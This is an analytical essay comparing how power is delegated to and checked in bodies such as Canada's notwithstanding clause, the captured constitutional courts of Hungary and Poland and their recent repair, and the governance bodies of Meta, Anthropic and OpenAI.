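Section 33 meets much of Bickel's objection. If a Canadian court blocks a law for violating a right that section 33 lets legislatures override, the representatives of living voters can restore the law by a simple majority, but they must do so openly. Western Standard's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* reports that Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, welcomed the Bill 21 ruling because it gave elected legislatures "the final word". In India, a legislature that disagrees with the judges about the basic structure can only wait for different judges.

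Waldron thought the clause's wording forces a legislature to announce that it is acting despite people's rights, when it may sincerely believe that the court misunderstood those rights. He also counted Canada among the countries where judges effectively have the last word, because Canadian politicians seldom used the clause at the time. Events since 2018 have weakened that second point. His objection to the wording still has some force, though Quebec's former premier François Legault tried to get around it by renaming section 33 the "parliamentary sovereignty clause", according to CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause*.

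Pre-emptive use creates a problem for Waldron's side as well. A legislature that overrides a ruling has at least had to read the court's reasons, but Quebec acted before any court had ruled. If the Supreme Court confirms in the Saskatchewan case that judges may issue declarations, Canada will come closer to the system Britain adopted in 1998, in which a court can declare that a statute violates rights but the statute stays in force until Parliament changes it. Voters would then know the judges' opinion when they decided whether to punish the government.

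The clause deals with only half of Ely's concern. Legislatures cannot use it to override the right to vote, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court struck down Ontario's limits on political advertising, despite the override, because they interfered with citizens' right to an informed vote. But they can override freedom of expression and association, which opposition parties also need, and the equality right that protects unpopular minorities. The check on misuse is an election, in which the majority votes on what it has done to the minority. This check worked for Ontario's education workers, who had the support of unions and a sympathetic public, but it has not worked for Muslim women in Quebec. Hindustan Times' *Canada’s Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s religious-symbols ban* reports that the Court acknowledged the law's "stigmatizing and deleterious effects" on them. Voters nevertheless re-elected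 the government that passed the law and have since chosen a party that wants to go further.

For Dworkin, this would show that the legislature should not have the last word. Waldron has a partial reply, since he makes his argument only for societies that take minority rights seriously. But people who disagree about Bill 21 also disagree about whether Quebec is such a society, and section 33 leaves that judgment to the majority that passed the law.

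The clause is also a poor defence against the sudden passions that Elster gives as a reason for constitutional courts. A frightened legislature can use it immediately by a simple majority, and the five-year limit starts only once the law is in force. Expiry makes it easier to abandon a bad decision later but cannot undo its effects. A graduate who gave up a teaching career in 2019 because she wore a headscarf will have lost ten years of it by the next renewal.

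## Hungary and Poland: how independent courts were captured

A government that can choose a constitutional court's judges does not need to override its rulings. Hungary's governing party took control of the country's constitutional court in this way after 2010, and Poland's did the same after 2015. Both courts kept most of their formal powers. Government control of a formally independent body that is supposed to check it is usually called capture. Germany amended its constitution in 2024 partly to prevent the same thing from happening there.

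### Hungary: a party that could amend the constitution

Hungary's Constitutional Court opened in January 1990 and soon became one of the most powerful in the world. Anyone could ask it to review a law, without showing that the law affected them. It abolished the death penalty in its first year and struck down parts of a Socialist-led government's austerity programme in 1995. A committee with one member from each parliamentary party nominated the judges, and parliament elected them by a two-thirds vote.

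In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally KDNP won 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats. They could now amend the constitution alone, but they held only two of the five places on the nominating committee. In July they amended the constitution to distribute those places in proportion to parliamentary seats, which let them fill any vacancy without the opposition. One of their first choices was István Stumpf, who had run Orbán's office in an earlier government.

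That October the court struck down a 98 per cent tax on large severance payments to public employees, because it applied to money people had already received. Within weeks parliament amended the constitution again, so that the court could annul budget and tax laws only for violating a few listed rights. These included human dignity and freedom of religion, but not property or equality. Parliament then passed a new version of the tax. In May 2011 the court struck down part of the new tax for violating human dignity, one of the rights it could still enforce against tax laws.

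The next month parliament enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and gave itself the power to choose the court's president, whom the judges had previously elected. Five new judges joined the court in September. A new constitution, the Fundamental Law, took effect in January 2012 without the support of any opposition party. It kept the limit on budget cases for as long as public debt exceeded half of national output, lengthened judges' terms from nine to 12 years, and ended the rule that had let anyone challenge any law.

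The court went on resisting for about a year. In 2012 it struck down a law that forced ordinary judges into early retirement and another that allowed punishment for sleeping rough. Fidesz responded in March 2013 with the Fourth Amendment, which put several of the annulled rules into the constitution, including the one on sleeping rough. The amendment also cancelled the force of the court's rulings from before 2012 and barred it from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. That spring, judges whom Fidesz had chosen without the opposition became a majority on the court. The constitutional lawyer Zoltán Szente later studied politically important cases from 2010 to 2014 and found that judges tended to vote with the side that had nominated them.

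Hungary had no eternity clause, so a party with two-thirds of the seats could lawfully change every rule that stood in its way.

### Poland: capture by ordinary law

Law and Justice (PiS) won a majority in Poland's parliament in October 2015 with 38 per cent of the vote, but fell far short of the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. It took over the Constitutional Tribunal by passing ordinary statutes and refusing to recognise the tribunal's rulings.

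The tribunal has 15 judges, who serve single nine-year terms. A bare majority of the Sejm, the lower house, can elect them. Five terms were due to end in late 2015. Shortly before the election, the outgoing parliament, led by the centrist Civic Platform, chose successors for all five. ČT24's *Polská ústavní krize. Jak reagovaly evropské instituce?* explains that two of these seats would become vacant only after the election, so the next parliament should have filled them.

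President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, refused to swear in any of the five. The new parliament annulled their elections and chose five judges of its own, and Duda swore in four of them in the middle of the night. Later that day, 3 December, the tribunal ruled that the old parliament had validly filled three of the seats and that the new parliament could fill only the other two.

The tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, gave no cases to the three judges whom PiS had elected to seats that were already filled, which left him with 12 judges. Parliament then passed a law that required 13 for a full bench, so he could lawfully hear important cases only if he admitted the three. The law also required a two-thirds majority to annul a statute and made the judges take cases in order of arrival, which would have delayed any review of new legislation.

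In March 2016 the 12 judges struck this law down without following the procedure it prescribed. Prime Minister Beata Szydło said that a decision reached in this way was not a ruling and refused to publish it. Polish rulings take effect only when the government prints them in the official journal, a clerical duty that her government used to block this ruling and others.

Rzepliński's term ended that December. A new law let Duda name an acting president, Julia Przyłębska, who admitted the three judges. She became permanent president a day later, without the required resolution of the judges' assembly, according to ČT24's *Polský ústavní soud není nezávislý a nestranný, uvedl Soudní dvůr EU*. The tribunal was useful to the government from then on. In 2020 it banned abortion for severe foetal defects, a measure PiS had not managed to get through parliament.

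### What the European courts held

In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Xero Flor, a turf company. One of the three disputed judges had sat on the panel that dismissed the company's constitutional complaint, and the European court held that such a panel was not a "tribunal established by law". The ruling did not settle whether the Constitutional Tribunal was a proper court when none of the three was sitting.

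The EU's Court of Justice went further on 18 December 2025. Its press release, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), said that the whole tribunal lacked independence and impartiality because of serious irregularities in the appointment of three judges and its president. The European Commission had brought the case over two 2021 rulings in which the tribunal declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with Poland's constitution. ČT24 reports that the Court of Justice also rejected any appeal to Poland's "constitutional identity" and held that national courts cannot decide alone how far the EU's powers extend. That restriction seems to apply equally to the German constitutional court, which refused to follow the Court of Justice in 2020, although few people doubt the German court's independence.

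A former PiS prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation", according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). But the Court of Justice cannot appoint or dismiss Polish judges, so Polish politicians still had to work out how to comply.

### Strong courts as insurance

In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), the American legal scholar Tom Ginsburg asked why politicians create courts that can strike down their own laws. He compared creating such a court to buying insurance. A party that may lose the next election wants protection from the winners, who might rig the rules or persecute it. In return, it accepts that the same court will sometimes rule against it while it governs.

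A small example shows when the insurance is worth buying. Suppose that a strong court costs a party 2 for each term it spends in government and saves it 6 for each term in opposition. If *p* is the chance that the party will govern next term, it gains from having the court when:

6(1 − *p*) > 2*p*

This is true when *p* is below three-quarters. A party with an even chance of winning expects to gain 3 − 1 = 2. A party that is 90 per cent sure of winning expects to lose 1.2, so it would rather weaken the court. Its opponents still want the insurance but lack the votes to keep it.

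Ginsburg's own cases were in Asia. South Korea's main political camps were evenly matched when they agreed on the 1987 constitution, and they created a strong court that citizens could petition directly. In Mongolia, where former communists dominated, the constitution let parliament reject some of the court's decisions.

Hungary fits the theory well. The communists and the opposition agreed to create the court in 1989, when neither knew who would win the first free election. In 2009 Orbán told supporters that one large party could dominate politics for 15 to 20 years, and by 2010 the Socialists had collapsed. Fidesz did not expect to need the court's protection, so it had little reason to keep the court independent.

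Poland is harder for the theory to explain, because PiS had lost power in 2007 and could expect to lose it again, as it did in 2023. The theory still works if PiS thought a hostile tribunal would block most of its programme. If a governing party's loss from a strong court were 10 instead of 2, the party would want one only if its chance of governing were below 37.5 per cent. But a theory explains less if researchers can adjust these losses after the event to fit any outcome.

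Both parties also insured themselves by filling the court with allies on long terms, who may protect a defeated party better than a neutral court would. Civic Platform's early election of two judges in 2015 looks like a smaller attempt to do the same. Expecting to lose can therefore lead a party to respect a court or, if the rules let it choose judges alone, to pack it. Poland's rules always allowed this. Hungary's two-thirds rule should have prevented it, but the electoral system turned 53 per cent of the vote into more than two-thirds of the seats.

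### The governments' defence

Fidesz and PiS both argued that the earlier courts were partisan and unaccountable. The Hungarian court's first president, László Sólyom, had written of an "invisible constitution" behind the written one, which critics took as a licence for judges to invent rules. Fidesz said that voters had given it a mandate for a new constitutional order. Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of PiS, complained of "legal impossibilism", meaning that courts kept elected governments from changing anything. These arguments are versions of the serious general case against judicial review.

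PiS also had a genuine grievance. If all five judges elected before the 2015 election had taken their seats, Civic Platform and its partner would have chosen 14 of the tribunal's 15 judges. Some of the tribunal's judges had helped draft the law under which the five were elected. The Center for Fundamental Rights' *The War over the Constitutional Tribunal* presents the dispute as part of a struggle over the sovereignty of Central European states.

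The record does not support the remedy, however. The tribunal agreed with PiS about the two seats, which a court controlled by Civic Platform would have been unlikely to do. That October, it had also ruled against the outgoing government over how much people could earn before paying tax. PiS could have lawfully filled the two seats and waited for other judges' terms to end. In Hungary, the old court had ruled against both Socialist and Fidesz governments, and its judges had needed support from more than one party to be appointed.

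Some of Fidesz's changes were defensible. Few countries let anyone challenge any law, and the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutions, accepted that Hungary could end this right. But neither Fidesz nor PiS made its country's constitutional court less partisan. Fidesz appointed László Salamon, who had chaired the parliamentary committee that prepared the new constitution, and PiS appointed Stanisław Piotrowicz, who had steered its judicial reforms through the Sejm. An open legislative override like Canada's more directly addresses the worry that judges answer to nobody.

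### Poland's dilemma of repair

PiS lost its majority in October 2023, and a coalition under Donald Tusk took office that December. The coalition faced a dilemma because the rule that governments may not dismiss judges protects captured judges as well as independent ones. Captured judges who stay in place can obstruct a new government for years, but if it dismisses them, the next government can do the same, and judges will know that their jobs depend on elections.

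Removing only the unlawfully appointed judges would not have been enough, because most of the tribunal's judges had been lawfully elected by a PiS majority. A party that governs for eight years can expect to fill about 13 of 15 nine-year seats. Some politicians wanted to end every sitting judge's term by constitutional amendment. The Venice Commission advised in December 2024 that this would breach European standards, as TVN24's *Venice Commission* reported, but the commission accepted that judges appointed to seats that were already filled could be removed.

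Tusk's coalition passed two bills to reform the tribunal in September 2024. Duda sent them to the tribunal itself for review, according to ruleoflaw.pl's *Duda Blocks Changes to the Constitutional Tribunal, Refers Bills for Preventive Review*. The government ignored the tribunal's rulings and left vacant seats unfilled. It also stopped publishing the rulings, as Szydło had done, although the Venice Commission recommended publishing them with a note on their legal status. Zbigniew Bogucki, head of the president's chancellery, accused the coalition of leaving seats vacant for more than 15 months to paralyse the tribunal (300Polityka, *Bogucki*, 2026). He had a point, since the coalition had a duty to fill them.

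In March 2026, after the EU judgment, the Sejm elected six judges to the tribunal. Poland's new president, Karol Nawrocki, another PiS ally, accepted the oaths of only two. According to Infostart's *Alkotmányos káosz fenyeget Lengyelországban* (2026), the tribunal had nine judges and needed 11 for a full bench. The two he accepted completed the full bench without giving the new judges a majority. The other four took their oaths in parliament, but the tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, turned them away.

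In May the Strasbourg court ordered the tribunal to accept the new judges. The tribunal replied that Strasbourg had no authority over the matter and then endorsed President Nawrocki's refusal to swear them in, as Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges* (2026) reported. In October the Venice Commission concluded that the president's part in the oath was ceremonial and that judges could take it another way if he refused, according to TVN24's *Komisja Wenecka*.

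On 30 October the new judges entered the building. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, declared herself acting head because she had the longest judicial experience. *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) describes this rule. She suspended Święczkowski, and police kept him out of the grounds. According to The Straits Times' *Poland's president accuses Tusk of forced takeover of country's top court*, Nawrocki turned his plane back from a trip to Africa and spoke of a "forcible takeover". Tusk answered that restoring the rule of law was sometimes painful and required decisive action.

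A chamber of the Supreme Court annulled the suspension in November, as Rzeczpospolita's *Święczkowski i Sochański jednak nie zawieszeni?* reported. On 26 November the tribunal's own disciplinary court suspended Święczkowski again, this time for 12 months. TVN24's *Sąd dyscyplinarny zdecydował w sprawie Bogdana Święczkowskiego* gives the court's reasons, including his exclusion of five elected judges and his failure to get a 2027 budget adopted. Two of those five judges sat on the court's three-member panel. His lawyers asked for the panel's removal, and RMF24's *Jest decyzja ws. Święczkowskiego. Sąd dyscyplinarny TK poinformował* reports that another of the five, Maciej Berek, rejected the request.

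The new judges have the better legal claim to their seats because, unlike the seats given to PiS's three judges in 2015, theirs were vacant and the Sejm had the right to fill them. But people who had a personal stake in the dispute should not have judged it. The choice of Berek in September also damaged the government's case, because he is very close to Tusk, according to Notes from Poland's *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge* (2026). In *The Rule of Law à la Carte*, Jerzy Kwaśniewski, a conservative lawyer, accuses the European Commission of judging Tusk's government more gently than PiS. That charge is harder to make against the Venice Commission, which has criticised both sides.

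Poland has not restored an independent tribunal. Święczkowski denies that he is suspended, and talks on a cross-party settlement have stalled. About 1,100 cases are pending, some for more than ten years.

### Hungary's faster repair

Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's 2026 election, enough to amend the constitution as Fidesz had done. On 13 July parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment by 139 votes to six, with Fidesz boycotting. ConstitutionNet's *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* explains that the amendment restored the full range of cases the Constitutional Court can hear and reintroduced an age limit of 70, which ended four judges' terms on 1 September. One of the four was the court's president, Péter Polt, whom Lidovky.cz's *V Maďarsku schválili dodatek k ústavě, cílí na konec prezidenta* describes as a reputed ally of Orbán. Cotidianul's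 *Parlamentul Ungariei îl demite pe președinte printr-o reformă constituțională* reports that the amendment also shortened judges' terms.

| Rule | Before 2010 | Under Fidesz | Since the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Who chooses the court's president | The judges | Parliament | The judges |
| Budget and tax laws | Full review | Review for a few rights only | Full review |
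| Term | 9 years | 12 years | 9 years |
| Age limit | 70 | None from 2013 | 70 |

The age limit applies to every judge and restores an older rule, so it is easier to defend than dismissing judges by name. But parliament knew which judges it would remove. Fidesz had used the same method on ordinary judges in 2012, when it lowered their retirement age from 70 to 62, and the EU's Court of Justice held that this was age discrimination.

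The amendment also removed Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen in 2024. He called it unconstitutional but signed it. He could have sent it to the Constitutional Court, but Vesti.bg's *Унгарският президент се самоотстрани от поста, огъвайки се под натиска на Магяр* notes that Orbán's 2013 amendment allowed the court to examine only the procedure. That restriction had freed Fidesz from judicial review while it governed, but left it without protection in opposition. In August the court rejected three complaints from Fidesz for lack of jurisdiction, according to Novinky's *Ústavní soud dal Magyarovi zelenou, když odmítl stížnosti Orbánovy strany*.

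Critics of Orbán were uneasy as well. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee pointed out in its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) that the government allowed five days for public comment on the draft, when ordinary legislation needs at least eight. Human Rights Watch thought the changes recalled the Fidesz era, according to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*. András Baka, a former Supreme Court president whose term Fidesz had cut short, however, thought Magyar's approach justified if it led to a new constitutional order. The amendment also limits members of parliament to 12 years in office, which will bar almost two-thirds of the deputies of Fidesz and its ally from standing in 2030.

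The court has regained its powers, but its independence is unproven. All 11 judges who stayed took office while Fidesz governed, and Tisza has enough seats to elect the other four without any other party's votes. Magyar has promised a new constitution, drafted with the public. A rule requiring the opposition's agreement to elect judges, like the one in force before July 2010, would limit Tisza now and protect it if Fidesz returned to power.

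## Oversight bodies created by AI and technology companies

Three companies have borrowed features of independent agencies or courts to oversee their own conduct. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an Oversight Board that rules on what users may post. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects company directors. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's board. A company that sets up such a body writes its rules, funds it and usually picks its first members, whereas Fidesz and Law and Justice had to change or evade rules that earlier politicians had written.

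| | Meta's Oversight Board | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the mandate | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI, on terms agreed with two attorneys general |
| Who chooses the members | The board, subject to formal appointment | The trustees | The foundation's directors |
| What it decides | Whether a post stays up | Who fills most seats on the company's board | Who sits on the company's board, and whether a model is safe to release |
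| What the public sees | Reasoned decisions, dissents and annual reports | Trustees' names, and the terms in share filings | The terms agreed with the attorneys general |
| Who can end it | Meta, by not renewing its funding | All seven founders, with a majority of voting shareholders | The foundation's directors, after notice to the attorneys general |

### Meta's Oversight Board

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted an outside body to hear appeals against the removal of posts. Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019) called the plan a "Facebook Supreme Court". A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the oversight board to review a decision, and Meta can also refer cases. The board chooses which cases to hear. A five-member panel drafts the decision, including its reasons and any dissents, and the whole board reviews it before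 publication. The panel members' names stay secret for their safety.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board have strong job security. According to Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019), people the company consulted that year worried that it would keep the power to dismiss members, so the charter gave that power to a separate trust. Under the Oversight Board (2023) charter, trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but never for a decision about content. The Oversight Board (2025) bylaws also require two-thirds of the other members to vote for removal. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total, and their terms renew automatically if they have done their contractual work, so they have little reason to please Meta as a term runs out.

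The Oversight Board's funding is less secure. Facebook, now Meta, put $130 million into the trust that funds the board to cover six years, according to Lawfare, and added $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take this money back. But it appoints the trustees and decides on future funding after reading the trust's annual reports, so it could close the board by letting the money run out.

Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, but it does not have to follow the board's policy advice. In 2023, for example, the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta had left the video up as newsworthy. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

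In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had consistently followed its binding decisions and had implemented about 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations. This is a good record, although a company can most easily accept the advice that burdens it least. The board's few hundred rulings also cover only a tiny share of the posts that Meta removes or leaves up. The board can ask Meta to apply a ruling to identical posts, which Meta does "to the extent technically and operationally feasible", according to Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019).

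The board's main weakness is that it judges posts by rules Meta can rewrite. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The bylaws allow Meta to ask the board for an opinion before changing a policy but do not require it to, and Meta did not ask about these changes. In April the board complained that Meta had announced them hastily, outside its regular procedure, and had not disclosed whether it had first examined the effects on human rights. Later that year Meta did ask for the board's advice on extending the user notes to other countries.

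Meta can permanently get around a line of Oversight Board rulings by editing its own rules, whereas a Canadian legislature that uses section 33 of the Charter has to renew the override every five years to keep it in force.

The board also depends on Meta for information. In 2021 the board said that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts an extra layer of review. The company had failed to mention the system when it asked the board to rule on Donald Trump's suspension. Under the current bylaws, the board can request any information it reasonably needs, but the bylaws say only that Meta "may" provide anything beyond a short list of basic facts about each case.

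### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's founders thought this insufficient because the law allows such directors to consider the public interest, but nobody outside the company can make them do so. The founders therefore gave five trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to elect some of its directors.

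Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and advise the company's leaders. One trustee, Ben Bernanke, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasts, and Anthropic recruited him for his experience of economies in crisis. The trust owns a single share, which pays nothing and which it cannot sell. That share lets the trust elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

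The fourth seat may be less secure than this suggests. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of press coverage, reports that the trust elects three directors but only nominates the fourth. Appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. If so, the trust can block the founders' choice for the deciding seat but cannot fill it alone. The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, except by electing directors willing to do so.

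The trustees' mandate is very broad. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the company's stated purpose, to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity." Tucker would object to this, as he does to the "public interest" standard in American communications law, because nobody could tell from the text whether the trustees had failed. The trustees also have no duty to publish reasons for their decisions. The agreement governing the trust was still unpublished in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

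### Who can overrule the trustees

In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a supermajority of stockholders could amend its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this as a "failsafe" against the trustees and says the required supermajority would rise as the company's technology became more powerful. The exact threshold was not public. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic had therefore never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

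Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion. Under new terms set out in the filings for the sale, the seven founders share control of a company that holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them. Dissolving the trust requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

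Outside investors can no longer threaten the trust on their own, and any one founder who supports it can save it. But if all seven founders want to remove the trustees, the remaining obstacle may be small. If the founders' 50.1 per cent counts towards the shareholder majority, they would need nobody else. Otherwise they would need allies, and Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, told NPR that employees could fill that role. He imagined founders and employees joining forces to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests.

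Anthropic's founders and employees now have a great deal at stake in such a dispute. NPR reports that each founder's holding is worth more than $20 billion and that the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Almost $70 billion of this is due within a year, more than twice the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. It has enough cash to survive a short delay, but a long one could be very expensive.

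Amodei said at the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. The founders' votes make it easier for him to disappoint investors, but it is unclear whether they would protect the trustees from the founders, whose power the trust is partly meant to check.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It added a commercial arm in 2019 to attract capital, but the nonprofit's board kept legal control, and investors had no vote. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

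OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, and no shareholder or official could override it. But almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Within five days Altman had returned and most of the directors who dismissed him had left the board.

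OpenAI's directors lacked the public support that had saved the German central bank in 1956, and they made it harder to get by publishing only a few sentences to explain why they had dismissed Sam Altman. Majone's duty to give reasons usually protects the public, but fulfilling it might have protected the board in this case. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety.

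### The 2025 settlement

OpenAI then tried to free its commercial arm from the nonprofit's control. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials must by law ensure that charities use their assets for their stated purposes. In October 2025 they allowed a restructuring with conditions.

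OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26 per cent of the corporation's shares. Only the foundation can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to hold back a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow its release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a board member. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

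On paper, this committee has more direct power over AI development than Anthropic's trustees, who can act only through the directors they elect. Its independence is less clear. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board.

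The committee also has to withstand the kind of employee revolt that defeated the board in 2023, and its new powers don't make staff less likely to leave. OpenAI's planned public share sale would add to the pressure. The company filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, but NPR reports that Altman has since delayed the sale.

### Caputo's proposal for safety teams

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024), Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, drew a different lesson from the events of November 2023. He argued that a board cannot check a chief executive if it learns about risks only from the chief executive's appointees.

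He traced how OpenAI, as it was then organised, would handle a warning. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. The group decided whether to pass the matter to management and the board. Management chose a response, which the board could veto. But the chief executive only had to consult the board before appointing the group's members, their places rotated every year, and nothing protected them from dismissal. If the group decided that a warning was unfounded, the board might never learn enough to use its veto.

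Caputo proposed treating these teams somewhat like the Federal Reserve. They would report directly to the board, which would ratify appointments, and members would have protection from removal. Their funding would be separate and would not depend on the company's growth. He accepted that this would slow decisions and use resources. He thought that outside regulation would still be necessary, and that democratic oversight was a better way to protect the public.

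The Federal Trade Commission, one of his two models, has since lost its removal protection in *Slaughter*, but that ruling does not prevent a company from giving its own staff similar protection.

The proposal would probably improve the information a board receives, because a researcher who cannot easily be fired has less reason to soften a report. But separate funding covers only salaries, and a safety researcher who owns shares in the company still loses money if a warning delays a profitable model. To copy the Fed more fully, a company would also have to limit what its safety staff may own, as Anthropic does with its trustees. This would cost safety staff a lot of money at a time when their colleagues are becoming multimillionaires.

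### Tallarita's doubt

Tallarita doubts that any of these structures can restrain the profit motive. According to Caputo, Tallarita thinks a safety team will not survive unless some power built into the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. Caputo thinks the events at OpenAI support this view, and notes that almost half of its safety researchers left in the following year.

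OpenAI's old board, however, was rooted in the company's basic structure, and the directors still lost. The case therefore suggests that meeting Tallarita's condition is not enough, because legal control gives directors little power when a company's value lies in employees who can leave together and investors who can fund them elsewhere. Governments face this problem less often, since a country's wage-setters cannot quickly move to a rival central bank.

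One failure does not show that such bodies always fail, and the companies have changed their designs since. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, expects the real test to come when "the question of public benefit becomes costly". Meta's board has already faced a mild version of that test. Meta obeyed its rulings on single posts, which required little of the company, but made the far more important changes of January 2025 without asking the board.

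### Power that no legislature gave

No legislature delegated power to these bodies, so none can withdraw it. Congress could repeal the Federal Reserve's mandate, and New Zealand's parliament has rewritten its central bank's objective twice since 2018. Lawmakers could not change the aims of Anthropic's trustees in the same way, because the trustees' authority comes from a private contract. Lawmakers could still regulate what the company does, and the trustees would have to work within that law.

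In one respect, companies fit the theory of commitment better than countries do. Elster doubted that politicians ever bind themselves rather than their opponents, but Anthropic's founders did restrict their own control over their company. However, the people whom a dangerous AI model would harm had no say in this arrangement, including what the trustees should value, and they cannot vote out the founders who could dissolve the trust.

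The attorneys general are a partial exception. Both are elected officials, and they obtained terms that OpenAI had not offered. NPR reported in November 2026 that California was suing OpenAI over a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which shows that the state is willing to confront OpenAI. However, the attorneys general had influence over OpenAI's structure because it began as a charity. Anthropic and Meta have always been businesses, so no attorney general had a similar opportunity to set conditions for the trust or the Oversight Board.

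## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Central banks, constitutional courts and the bodies that technology companies have set up hold power that somebody else gave up. They differ in how easily anyone could take that power back and how outsiders can tell whether they are using it well. The entries for Hungary and Poland describe the rules before the governing parties changed them.

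| Body | Mandate | Remove officials | Override a decision | Repeal the mandate | Undo the effects | Transparency | How people judge performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesbank, 1957 Act | Protect the currency | Not over policy | Government could delay it for two weeks | Simple majority | Rates yes, lost jobs no | Council minutes stayed private | Inflation |
| ECB | Price stability first; the bank defines it | EU court, for misconduct or incapacity | Nobody | All 27 member states | Rates yes, lost jobs no; bond sales are slow | Accounts of meetings | Inflation against 2% |
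| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | Price stability; the minister sets the target | For cause | Published order, up to 12 months, renewable | Simple majority | Rates yes, lost jobs no | Remit, reasons, meeting records | Inflation against a range |
| Bank of England | Price stability first; the Treasury defines it | Not over policy | Treasury order in extreme circumstances | Simple majority | Rates yes, lost jobs no | Minutes, each member's vote and reasons | Inflation against 2% |
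| US Federal Reserve | Jobs, prices and long-term rates, unranked | For cause, after notice and a hearing | New law | New law | Rates yes, lost jobs no | Minutes and votes | Inflation and unemployment |
| German Constitutional Court | Enforce the Basic Law | Not over rulings | Two-thirds of both chambers, except on protected principles | The same; the core only by a new constitution | Partly: some annulled laws can return | Reasons and dissents | No agreed measure |
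| Indian Supreme Court | Enforce the constitution and its "basic structure" | Parliament, for misbehaviour or incapacity | Amendment, outside the basic structure | Not lawfully, for the basic structure | Partly: some annulled laws can return | Reasons and dissents | No agreed measure |
| Canadian Supreme Court | Enforce the constitution, including the Charter | Parliament, for misconduct | Simple majority for many rights, five years at a time | Constitutional amendment | Partly: many annulled laws can return | Reasons and dissents | No agreed measure |
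| Hungarian Constitutional Court, early 2010 | Enforce the constitution | Not over rulings | Two-thirds of parliament | Two-thirds of parliament | Partly: annulled rules can return by amendment | Reasons and dissents | No agreed measure |
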